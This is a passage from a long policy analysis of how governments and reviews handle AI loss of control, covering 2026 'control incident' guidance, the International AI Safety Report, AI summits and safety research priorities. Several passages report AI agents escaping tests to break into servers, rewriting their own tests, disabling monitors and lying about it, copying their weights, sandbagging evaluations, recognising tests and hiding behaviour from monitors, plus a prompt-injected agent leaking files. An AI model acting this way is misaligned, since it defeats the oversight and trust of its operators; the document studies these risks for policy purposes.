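| An agent reads a web page with a hidden command to send out customers' files, and obeys | An adversary | No, it is a cyber-attack that works through the agent |
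| An agent in a closed test finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a stranger's server | Nobody | Yes |
| An agent starts looking for a way out of a closed test, and a monitor stops it | Nobody | Probably a near-miss |
| A coding agent rewrites the tests that its program is supposed to pass | Nobody | Only if the action counts as significant |

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. If an attacker planted the command, engineers can filter what the agent reads or limit whose orders it follows. If nobody did, they need to find out why the model acted as it did, and a better filter may not help. According to the National Law Review, a system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident.

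Real cases will be harder to sort. Investigators may need days to establish whether an agent read a hidden command. An attacker might tell an agent to copy a file, and the agent might switch off the activity log on its own to get this done. The copying was clearly instructed, but people could disagree about whether switching off the log was.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an executive at the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot, because the owner of a damaged system needs help whether or not an attacker was behind the agent. His company may benefit if businesses worry more about this, but he is right about the victim. His point is weaker as an objection to the definition, since existing guidance on cyber-attacks already covers hijacked systems. Including hijacked agents in the same category would also make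 it harder to count how often agents go wrong by themselves.

In the terms used for the other cases, a control incident is a serious act of misalignment by an agent. It usually falls far short of loss of control, because operators may end it within minutes. The definition does not cover routes to loss of control in which the agent does nothing uninstructed, such as deliberate misuse and the gradual handover of decisions.

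The definition still counts against the expectation, based on Wæver's work, that security officials will struggle with a danger that has no adversary behind it. The NSA helped to write it, and it applies only when there is no adversary. The agencies managed this by applying cybersecurity routines, in which staff detect, stop and report an intrusion, to a system that nobody has hacked. Those routines suit an agent that breaks out of a test, but they are much less suited to a model that behaves well only while people are watching, because it may never set off an alarm.

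The guidance covers a stage of development that Executive Order 14409 barely addresses. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (2026), CISA said the guidance was particularly for agents that companies have not yet released, including those with reduced safeguards. A company could lose control of such an agent long before having anything to submit for review.

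Compliance is voluntary, and the guidance gives CAISSI no power to stop a training run. It asks companies to share information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, but they only have to report what other laws already require. The National Law Review's contributors, who include a lawyer on NIST's AI consortium, expect the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A court might one day consider whether a company that ignored the guidance had been careless, which would give the guidance some force.

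### Incidents or framing

The guidance might have appeared because the security framing still allowed officials to address misalignment, or because events forced them to stop ignoring it. The order of events gives some support to both explanations.

The office was thinking about misbehaving AI before the Hugging Face attack in July. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by AI through "misuse or malfunction". Cihon worked for CAISI. The examples of malfunction included reward hacking and specification gaming, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in how people set or measured its task. Raunak and Cihon quoted the Action Plan's passage on preparing for failures as the reason for the work. NIST also described the guidance as progress on that passage when publishing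 it in October, according to ExecutiveGov.

The work had an official justification from 2025 and staff who understood the problem, but in May it did not look urgent. The office put malfunction in the same category as criminals and foreign hackers, and its examples of malfunction included chatbots that make things up or flatter their users. It planned to start with two projects, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction together. Five months later, it had published a document solely about agents that act without instructions.

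TechRadar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or tests. About half affected an outside party. A Mitiga executive counts over 80 cases but does not explain how he reached that number.

Political attention followed the same timing. In September, after reports of systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to police themselves. Under a voluntary accord, they agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designers intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). These commitments address misalignment without using the term. Trump had meanwhile called warnings about AI a "hoax",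 so a better argument had evidently not persuaded him.

The incidents are therefore the more likely reason that the subject came back when it did. They also made the risk "demonstrable", as the 2025 remit required, because an agent had broken into a real company. Framing probably mattered by helping to keep the office open. If the administration had closed it in 2025 because its name included the word "safety", the government would have had fewer people who could write the guidance. Advocates of reframing can claim this benefit, although there is no way to know whether Trump's officials would have closed the office.

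If incidents drive the government's interest, that interest depends on someone noticing and reporting them. Companies have been slow to do both. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company said this went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened. An office that tests models and publishes the results could find some of these problems before they hurt anyone, but CAISI had stopped publishing a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

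### November and the new Congress

NIST's report on the May workshop, published on 2 November, deals with harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (2026) reports that NIST will revise its main guide to computer security incidents. One part would deal with cybersecurity, and NIST is considering a second part on misuse and unintended actions. The agency also plans to convene developers and evaluators to discuss how to monitor and contain highly capable agents.

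Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, with different ideas of what the government should look for. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill to require reviews of powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026) reports that the NSA would have 30 days to examine each model and could extend that by another 30. Companies would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. The reviews would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but the list does not include loss of control.

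The bill would give reviewers the legal authority that both the British and American institutes lack. To get that authority, its sponsors chose the security argument and an intelligence agency, and they listed risks that suit that argument. The bill's stated purpose would not require reviewers to look for models that deceive their operators. A reviewer who found such deception might still mention it, particularly since developers would have to hand over their own safety tests.

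Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and some members want to address more than misuse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require more reporting of safety incidents. It would also require companies to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and let auditors examine it. Recursive self-improvement was the main concern in the British institute's November letter. Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the original bill, had not agreed to the changes.

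## The International AI Safety Report and the AI summits

The British and American institutes each answer to one government, which can change their instructions or tell them to stop publishing. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research for about 30 governments, so no single minister controls it. Its first full edition, in January 2025, covered bias, the environment and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, kept loss of control but dropped the other two. Over the same period, the United States stopped backing the report, and the summits that led to it turned from safety to investment and growth.

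### Who writes the report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support the report. The British government commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

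A team of more than 30 people writes the International AI Safety Report, and outside specialists review the early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A later draft goes to senior academics, companies, campaign groups and a panel of experts nominated by governments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers have the final say on which comments to accept.

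Governments have more power over the IPCC's reports than over the International AI Safety Report, because they approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. A government that dislikes what the AI report says about loss of control can ask for changes or withhold its support, but it can't strike out a sentence. Its support also means less, because a country can have a nominee on the report's panel without accepting the findings.

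The International AI Safety Report sets out what researchers know but recommends no policies, leaving that choice to governments. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. No one has to use the report's findings, but British ministers have done so at least once, when Peter Kyle cited the 2025 edition in explaining what the renamed AI Security Institute would study.

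AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter updates between editions, both under the title *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The November update covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

### What each edition covers

The tables of contents give a rough measure of how much attention each risk received.

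| Subject | Pages, January 2025 | Pages, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | 7 | 7 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 9 | 7 |
| All malicious use, including the two above | 26 | 26 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour markets | 9 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | No section |
| Environment | 11 | No section |
| Human autonomy | No section | 7 |
| Whole chapter on risks | 96 | 52 |

The section on loss of control became two pages shorter, as did the one on chemical and biological weapons. But the whole chapter shrank by almost half, so loss of control's share rose from about 10 percent to 15 percent. Part of that rise comes from moving eight pages on open-weight models, which anyone can download, to another chapter. Without those pages, the 2025 share would have been 11 percent. The longest section on any single risk was about the environment in 2025 and loss of control in 2026.

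Malicious use still has 26 pages, but now takes up half the chapter instead of about a quarter. The report has therefore moved towards misuse, as government policy has, mainly because it gives less space to bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. Loss of control shrank only slightly, from 10 pages to 8. This is weak evidence that misuse is crowding it out, since page counts are a crude measure and one large chart can fill half a page.

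Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report's scope after consulting widely. They now concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems and on which the science is least settled, and leave broader effects on society to other bodies, such as a new United Nations panel. They also dropped the separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research, although the section on jobs still discusses inequality between countries.

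Some of these cuts resemble decisions governments had already made for other reasons. Britain had removed bias from its institute's remit a year earlier, and the Trump administration had told NIST to remove climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. There is no evidence that either government asked the writers to do the same. Still, the first edition included an international assessment of biased AI, and readers would now have to look elsewhere for one.

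The new section on human autonomy covers part of what the first edition called passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. In one clinical study, doctors were about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without AI support after working with it for three months. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Both studies suggest how the people responsible for checking a system might gradually lose the skill or the habit, though neither shows a society losing control.

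### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition considered two conditions for an AI system to undermine human control, that it could do so and that it would use those abilities. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a third, that people must deploy the system somewhere it has the opportunity. They break this down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. For example, a model with an account at a cloud computing company has many more ways to copy itself than the same model deployed as a chatbot that answers questions about parcels.

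This condition is useful to officials because they can act on it without solving misalignment. A regulator may not be able to tell whether a model would try to evade its operators, but it can forbid a power company from giving the model control of the grid. The company would then lose any benefits the model might have brought.

The evidence on the first condition comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Models could not reliably carry out other steps they would need to keep running on their own, such as passing an identity check to rent computing power. They also lost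 track of long tasks.

An experiment with a simple video game illustrates how the second condition might arise. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned to reach a location rather than to pick up a coin. In another experiment, the reward itself was flawed, because people rated a model's answers and a convincing wrong answer could earn a high rating. Training on those ratings made the model better at convincing people that it was right without making it right more often.

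The 2025 edition gave more space to theory. Some mathematical models suggest that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid human control, since an overseer could interfere with the goal. One researcher's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off. But some of the main models unrealistically assume that a system is equally likely to learn any of the lessons its training allows. They also assume that an AI system has goals, which nobody can yet observe directly.

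By 2026 the International AI Safety Report had more experiments to discuss, some of which gave evidence that models could recognise when they were being tested. In some experiments, models scored worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A tester who sees a low score may therefore be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or just didn't use it.

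This edition of the International AI Safety Report is based on research published before December 2025, so it predates the cases in 2026 when AI agents broke out of tests and into real companies' networks. Its finding that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control may still hold, because people regained control in those cases. But its description of the worrying behaviour as mainly seen in laboratories was out of date within six months.

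### How sure the experts are

The International AI Safety Report's sections on loss of control express confidence in ordinary words rather than fixed labels such as the IPCC's "medium confidence". The 2025 report stated that experts agreed existing systems posed no meaningful risk of actively undermining human control. Experts disagreed about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The report considered it unlikely that systems would soon have the necessary abilities unless AI progressed extremely fast, in which case it could not rule this out.

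The 2026 edition describes a similar split. Some experts think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring them will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control is a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

The sceptics' claim that systems will never be capable enough is hard to test except by waiting, though each advance in systems' ability to work independently for long periods weakens it a little. Their claim about monitoring can be tested now, and the fact that some models recognise when they are being tested counts against it. A sceptic could fairly answer that researchers caught the models doing this, partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. That answer holds only while the written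 reasoning reliably indicates what a model will do, and in some experiments, penalising bad behaviour taught models to hide it.

The International AI Safety Report expresses more confidence about cyber-attacks, because criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the weaknesses in real software. But the report says it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

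AI's effect on jobs, which many people treat as a more practical concern than loss of control, is also uncertain. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, while others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people, so their disagreement depends on some of the same guesses about future capabilities as the debate over loss of control.

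### The United States withdraws its support

The panel for the 2025 edition had nominees from 30 countries, including an official from the US Commerce Department. Bengio and colleagues note that the 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries. The United States was missing. Bengio confirmed that the US government had declined to back the new edition. It had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one.

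The government gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for comment. Officials may have objected to the contents. They may also have wanted to avoid international commitments in general, since the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

American conduct at the United Nations supports the second explanation. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, American officials opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke at AI Safety Connect, an event alongside the UN General Assembly to discuss which uses or abilities of AI should be off limits. Participants from the Canadian, Chinese and Singaporean safety institutes did speak.

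But in Delhi in February 2026, the same month the report appeared, the United States joined dozens of other countries in endorsing a declaration on the benefits of AI. Neither document was binding, so a dislike of international rules can't fully explain why the United States endorsed the declaration but declined to support the report, which reviewed the risks.

There is no evidence that the International AI Safety Report lost American support because it kept loss of control in its scope. The first edition, completed under the Biden administration, also covered the subject, and the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan called for research on controlling AI. By 2026 the report had dropped bias and the environment, two subjects that Trump's officials disliked. Whatever the reason for those cuts, they did not secure American support.

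Losing the sponsor had little effect on the report. American academics helped write it, American companies reviewed it, and the team published it in time for the Delhi summit. CAISI kept its sponsor but had to stop publishing its tests four months later. An assessment with many backers can survive losing one of them more easily than an office with a single employer can. Acting on the findings is harder, because the government with the most power over leading AI companies no longer supports the review.

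### From Bletchley to Delhi

The report's founding text is the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley in 2023. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the signatories, including the United States and China, had agreed that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity. The declaration's wording was slightly weaker, warning of a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. In a passage quoted on the blog werd.io, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* asked developers to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, in particular to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

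*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) already included economic opportunity. It opens with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI and mentions inclusive economic growth in its first paragraph, but it adds this framing to a plain statement of the danger.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Asian companies made voluntary safety commitments. TVC News reports that governments and companies also planned to use the following summit, in Paris, to define "red lines", levels of risk that would require a response. The host named the Paris summit, held in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. US Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, and French President Emmanuel Macron was just as keen on business. The governments did not agree on any red lines.

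Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet". According to a guest on a Lawfare podcast, Britain said the text lacked important guidance on how to govern AI globally. Three days after the summit ended, the British government changed its own language on AI risk by renaming its safety institute.

*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* called the Paris summit a major shift in global AI policy. The shift was in what governments chose to discuss, since the earlier summits had not produced binding rules either. According to Lawfare, the same shift happened at the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, where safety concerns gave way to messages about prosperity.

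The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. Nolan (2026) mentioned both the declaration and a $200 billion boost in the headline of *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. In the declaration's preamble, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), governments wrote that AI's promise depends on sharing its benefits with all of humanity.

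The New Delhi Declaration has seven pillars. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, says they include access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, training, and secure and trusted systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary. India's public broadcaster, in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), summarized the declaration as a consensus on using AI for "economic growth and social good".

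This approach attracted many more governments. About 28 had signed at Bletchley. The Delhi declaration had 88 endorsements when the summit closed, including the United States, China, Britain and the European Union, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91. Those totals include international organisations, and the summits had different guest lists, so they don't measure how popular each message was. For many poorer countries, access to AI is also a more immediate problem than the behaviour of systems they don't build. But a government can endorse sharing the benefits of AI without doing anything to limit its risks.

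The report kept its focus when the summits changed theirs, although British and Indian ministers used its forewords to talk about growth, trust and inclusion. The wording of the 2023 Bletchley declaration helped. Bengio and colleagues quoted its passage on misuse and issues of control when they explained which risks they would concentrate on. The declaration also mentions fairness and privacy, so it could have justified a broader report, but it gave them a reason to keep covering the original risks whatever the latest host wanted to discuss.

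### The UN panel and the network of institutes

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may now cover some of the subjects that the report dropped. In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended creating the panel, according to CSIS. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the panel's first report informed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in summer 2026, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. The dialogue's topics include safe development, the effects of AI on economies and societies, and the needs of countries with little AI capacity.

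Having two reviews could work well if the UN panel covers bias and the environment as thoroughly as the first edition of the safety report did. It could also leave gaps if each group assumes the other is covering a subject. The United States has opposed the UN's efforts to govern AI, so moving a subject to the UN panel does not make American support more likely.

National AI safety institutes began working together in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a method and mentions neither safety nor security. Members could use that method to test whether a model helps with bioweapons or resists being shut down, so the name does not indicate which risks they will measure.

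### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from different countries kept working together on loss of control while the summits discussed growth. In May 2026 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries to agree on what safety researchers should study next. They came from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. No listed contributor gives a US government office as an affiliation.

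In July, Casper and Mindermann (2026) published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which includes a section on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. They describe such assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They agree with the *International AI Safety Report* that AI systems' current abilities fall short of what loss of control would require. But they think researchers can make the subject more concrete by measuring the separate abilities a system would need, such as copying itself, resisting shutdown or obtaining money and computing power.

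For example, a team might give an agent a fixed budget and a set of tools, then record how often it sets up a working copy of itself on another server. Success would be evidence about one component of the risk, but it would not show that the agent could hide the copy, pay for it and defend it against people trying to remove it. The result would depend on the tools and budget, so another team would need to know both before repeating the test.

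Models can recognise tests like this. Casper and Mindermann cite an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo decided its results could not reliably show whether the model was aligned, because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Casper and Mindermann suggest removing the clues that give a test away and watching for suspicious behaviour while the test runs.

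They also discuss ways people could lose control of AI even if no model deceives anyone. People might deliberately release agents designed to keep themselves running, and some agents have already earned cryptocurrency to pay their own costs. Or AI systems might slowly gain influence over businesses, culture and government until people could no longer direct them. A laboratory test of a single model would almost entirely miss this gradual loss of control.

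The consensus also argues on economic grounds that doubts about safety are holding back the adoption of AI agents, and that a few bad incidents could turn the public against the technology. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts both. These economic reasons support the original safety concern, since a company that wants reliable agents and a researcher worried about losing control both need ways to monitor and interrupt agents.

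A company would have less commercial reason to pay for studies of gradual disempowerment, or for an outside check on the AI systems it uses to supervise other AI systems. Casper and Mindermann list checking these supervising systems among their priorities for loss of control. They also call for clear red lines on when a model's ability to undermine control becomes unacceptable. Governments had been due to agree on red lines in Paris more than a year earlier.

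## Whether work on misuse also covers misalignment and loss of control

A power company that burns less coal emits less carbon dioxide and less soot, whatever its motive. A health argument could therefore support climate policy, and EPA's analysts could put a value on both reductions from a single rule. People who expect a security argument to work the same way for AI assume that work against terrorists and hackers also makes people less likely to lose control of AI systems.

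Some measures against misuse also help with loss of control, so how much they help depends on which ones a government or company chooses. Protecting a model's files from thieves also makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. But training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents has almost no effect on what it does without being asked.

### Six measures compared

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment and loss of control |
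|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse weapons questions | Reduces it | Almost none |
| Restricting who can use a model | Reduces it | Reduces it slightly, but not inside the developer |
| Protecting model weights | Reduces it | Reduces it by making escape harder |
| Cyber capability tests | Reveal how much a model could help a hacker | Reveal whether it could break out, but not whether it would |
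| Incident reporting | Reveals it afterwards | Reveals it afterwards, if the rules cover actions nobody ordered |
| Tests for unintended aims | Reveal little | Reveal misalignment, unless the model behaves differently in tests |

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining them. This makes the model less useful to someone who wants a poison recipe. But a model that breaks into a server on its own initiative has received no request to refuse. Training a model on examples of bad behaviour may also make its later misbehaviour harder to catch. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives this as an example of a limitation that companies should report.

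Restricting access means letting only vetted customers use a model at first and admitting others gradually. This keeps out many criminals. It also helps a little with misalignment, because fewer copies of the model are running and the company can withdraw it more easily. But, like the American export controls, it does little about a model that misbehaves inside the company that built it. Limiting what a model is allowed to do helps more with both risks than restricting access does. For example, an agent without permission to send money can't empty a bank account, whether or not a thief tells it to.

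Protecting model weights is the closest equivalent to burning less coal. An alarm that sounds whenever anyone copies the weights to an unapproved computer works the same way for a foreign spy, a dishonest employee and an AI agent. The EU code treats models as possible insider threats, which might copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. It recommends running them in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what they can reach.

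Even here the overlap is incomplete. Background checks on employees don't stop a model, and a model can do harm without leaving the company's computers, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The protection also ends if the company publishes the weights.

Cyber capability tests measure skills that a criminal would want for breaking into a company and that a model would need to break out of a sandbox. A low score is therefore reassuring about both misuse and loss of control, if the model was trying. A high score shows that the model could escape some defences, but not whether it would try. The British cyber tests revealed unsanctioned behaviour in summer 2026, but only by accident. Tests of chemical and biological knowledge are less relevant to loss of control, since knowing how to make a toxin doesn't help a model evade shutdown.

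Incident reporting can cover both risks with little extra work, but only if the rules require the right information. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which the model copies out its own weights. It has two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The report must eventually analyse the cause, so investigators should learn whether a person directed the model. The American definition of a "control incident" separates incidents that a person directed from those that nobody did from the start. A system that collected only reports of crimes would miss many incidents that nobody directed.

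These deadlines start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so they would not have sped up Anthropic's discovery of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Direct tests for unintended aims give a model an opportunity to misbehave and record what it does. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to tidy up a computer system and give it access to the controls for its own monitor. If the agent turns off the monitor, the researcher has seen behavior that a misuse test, such as asking about nerve agents, would not reveal. Tests for unintended aims, in turn, reveal little about misuse, because a model that never acts without instructions may still obey a criminal. Perfect obedience would therefore make misuse worse, even though it would solve the problem of unintended aims.

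### What companies have specified

Companies have described their measures against misuse and theft in much more detail than their measures against loss of control. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety policies, all published after the Seoul summit, on 65 criteria. The criteria come largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

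They sorted protective measures into three groups. Containment keeps people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself elsewhere. Deployment measures, such as refusals and filters, prevent misuse. Assurance is meant to show that a model won't cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities, and is the main protection against loss of control. The best company scored 74 percent on containment, 40 percent on deployment and 30 percent on assurance, where the median was 6 percent.

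The best score was for containment, which is some comfort because containment helps against both risks. But containment scores varied widely, and xAI and Naver scored zero. Stelling and colleagues found mostly research plans for assurance. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for models at its highest level of misalignment risk.

Companies also set clearer limits for misuse. xAI named a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but gave no equivalent for loss of control. Cohere left out autonomy and self-replication because it considered the research immature, which may be an honest judgement but means that the least understood risk also gets the least preparation.

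The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good private safeguards and a short policy would score badly. Some policies have changed since they were scored. Low scores on assurance partly reflect the state of the science, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a capable model has no unintended aims. That is a reason to fund this research directly, since better filters and security won't show whether a model has such aims.

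### How the answer depends on the overlap

A simple calculation shows what happens when an office moves money from loss of control to misuse. Useful coverage of loss of control is the direct work plus the share of misuse work that also helps:

coverage = direct work + (overlap × misuse work)

Suppose an office does 100 units of work, 40 on loss of control and 60 on misuse, and a quarter of the misuse work also helps with loss of control. The office then does 40 + (0.25 × 60) = 55 units of work that helps with loss of control. If it moves everything to misuse, that figure falls by more than half, to 0.25 × 100 = 25, even though the budget and the total amount of work are unchanged.

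These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real overlap. The result changes a great deal with it:

| Overlap | Coverage with 40 direct, 60 misuse | Coverage with 100 misuse | Share of coverage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 55 | 25 | 45% |
| 50% | 70 | 50 | 71% |
| 75% | 85 | 75 | 88% |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100% |

If all work on misuse also covered misalignment and loss of control, the reason for doing it would make no difference, just as burning less coal cuts both soot and carbon dioxide whatever the motive. If none of it did, misuse work would be like a filter that catches soot but lets all the carbon dioxide through.

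An office can change the overlap by choosing different misuse work. Suppose refusal training has an overlap of 5 percent, weight protection 60 percent and cyber tests 30 percent. An office that divides its 60 misuse units into 30, 15 and 15 gets:

(30 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.60) + (15 × 0.30) = 1.5 + 9 + 4.5 = 15

That is the 25 percent overlap in the first example. If the office moved the 30 units of refusal training to weight protection, the 60 units would contribute 31.5 instead of 15, and total coverage would rise from 55 to 71.5. The office could justify the whole change on security grounds.

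Reframing might also bring in more money. With a 25 percent overlap and no direct work, the office would need 220 units of misuse work to get back to 55 (55 ÷ 0.25), so its budget would have to more than double on the strength of the security argument. With a 75 percent overlap, it would need about 113 units to get back to its higher starting point of 85 (85 ÷ 0.75). If the office would otherwise have closed, even 25 is better than nothing, and this is the strongest argument for the view that the new names saved these institutions.

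The formula overvalues misuse work in one respect, because it treats all coverage as interchangeable. However much an office spends on protecting model weights, that work won't show whether a model intends to deceive its operators, so the office also needs some direct tests for this.

### Khlaaf and West's objection

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, dispute the assumption behind all of this, that testing models for dangerous abilities and unintended aims is a sensible way to make AI safer. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and their paper expands on the criticism Khlaaf made when Britain renamed its institute. They argue that AI developers have weakened the standards that already protected the public and the armed forces from dangerous technology.

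Their model is the nuclear industry. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed early methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power during the Cold War. He thought specialists should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the routine risks people already accept. Engineers could then try to show that a plant met the limit.

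According to Khlaaf and West, AI developers set their own limits without a public decision. For example, they promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or say how small the chance must be. They justify moving quickly by citing a race with China and speculative dangers to human existence. They also borrow terms from safety engineering and change their meaning, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism".

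| Term | In established practice | As AI developers use it, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting dangerous abilities |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting | A general argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe |
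| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Trying to get harmful answers out of a model |

Khlaaf and West worry mainly about military use. An officer who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it meets military standards and let the model help choose targets. But a general test can't show that a model is fit for that job, just as aviation authorities don't certify vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West name the UK AI Security Institute among the bodies that they say took the wrong approach.

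Khlaaf and West attack the way governments and companies use security to promote AI. They also object to both alignment research and tests for misuse, because they think these draw attention away from how a particular system fails in a particular place. They fear that people will lose control over the use of force through errors and insecure components, rather than through a model's own aims.

They are right that limits are missing. Stelling and colleagues, who take loss of control seriously, found that none of the 12 companies defined the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Public limits would also make it easier to notice when a company or government relaxed them.

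Khlaaf and West's preferred methods would be poorly suited to misalignment, though. The strictest grade they cite allows a safety system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. An engineer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone. That might work for a valve, but a model that recognises tests could pass all 30,000 and still misbehave in use. They also treated models acting autonomously to cause harm as speculative, which is harder to maintain now that agents have broken into real companies' networks without being instructed to.

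### The case for security institutions

Supporters of the security approach can answer that someone has to do the testing, and that security institutions are best able to do it. These institutions can handle secret knowledge about weapons and have long experience with opponents who hide what they are doing. A model that conceals its abilities poses a similar problem to a dishonest employee. The NSA's part in defining control incidents shows that an intelligence agency can apply this experience when there is no human enemy.

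The experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter offer some support. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, they urge the European Commission to learn from the UK AI Security Institute, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also recommend expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, and complain that its staff were so busy with deadlines that nobody was assigned to track new developments in AI.

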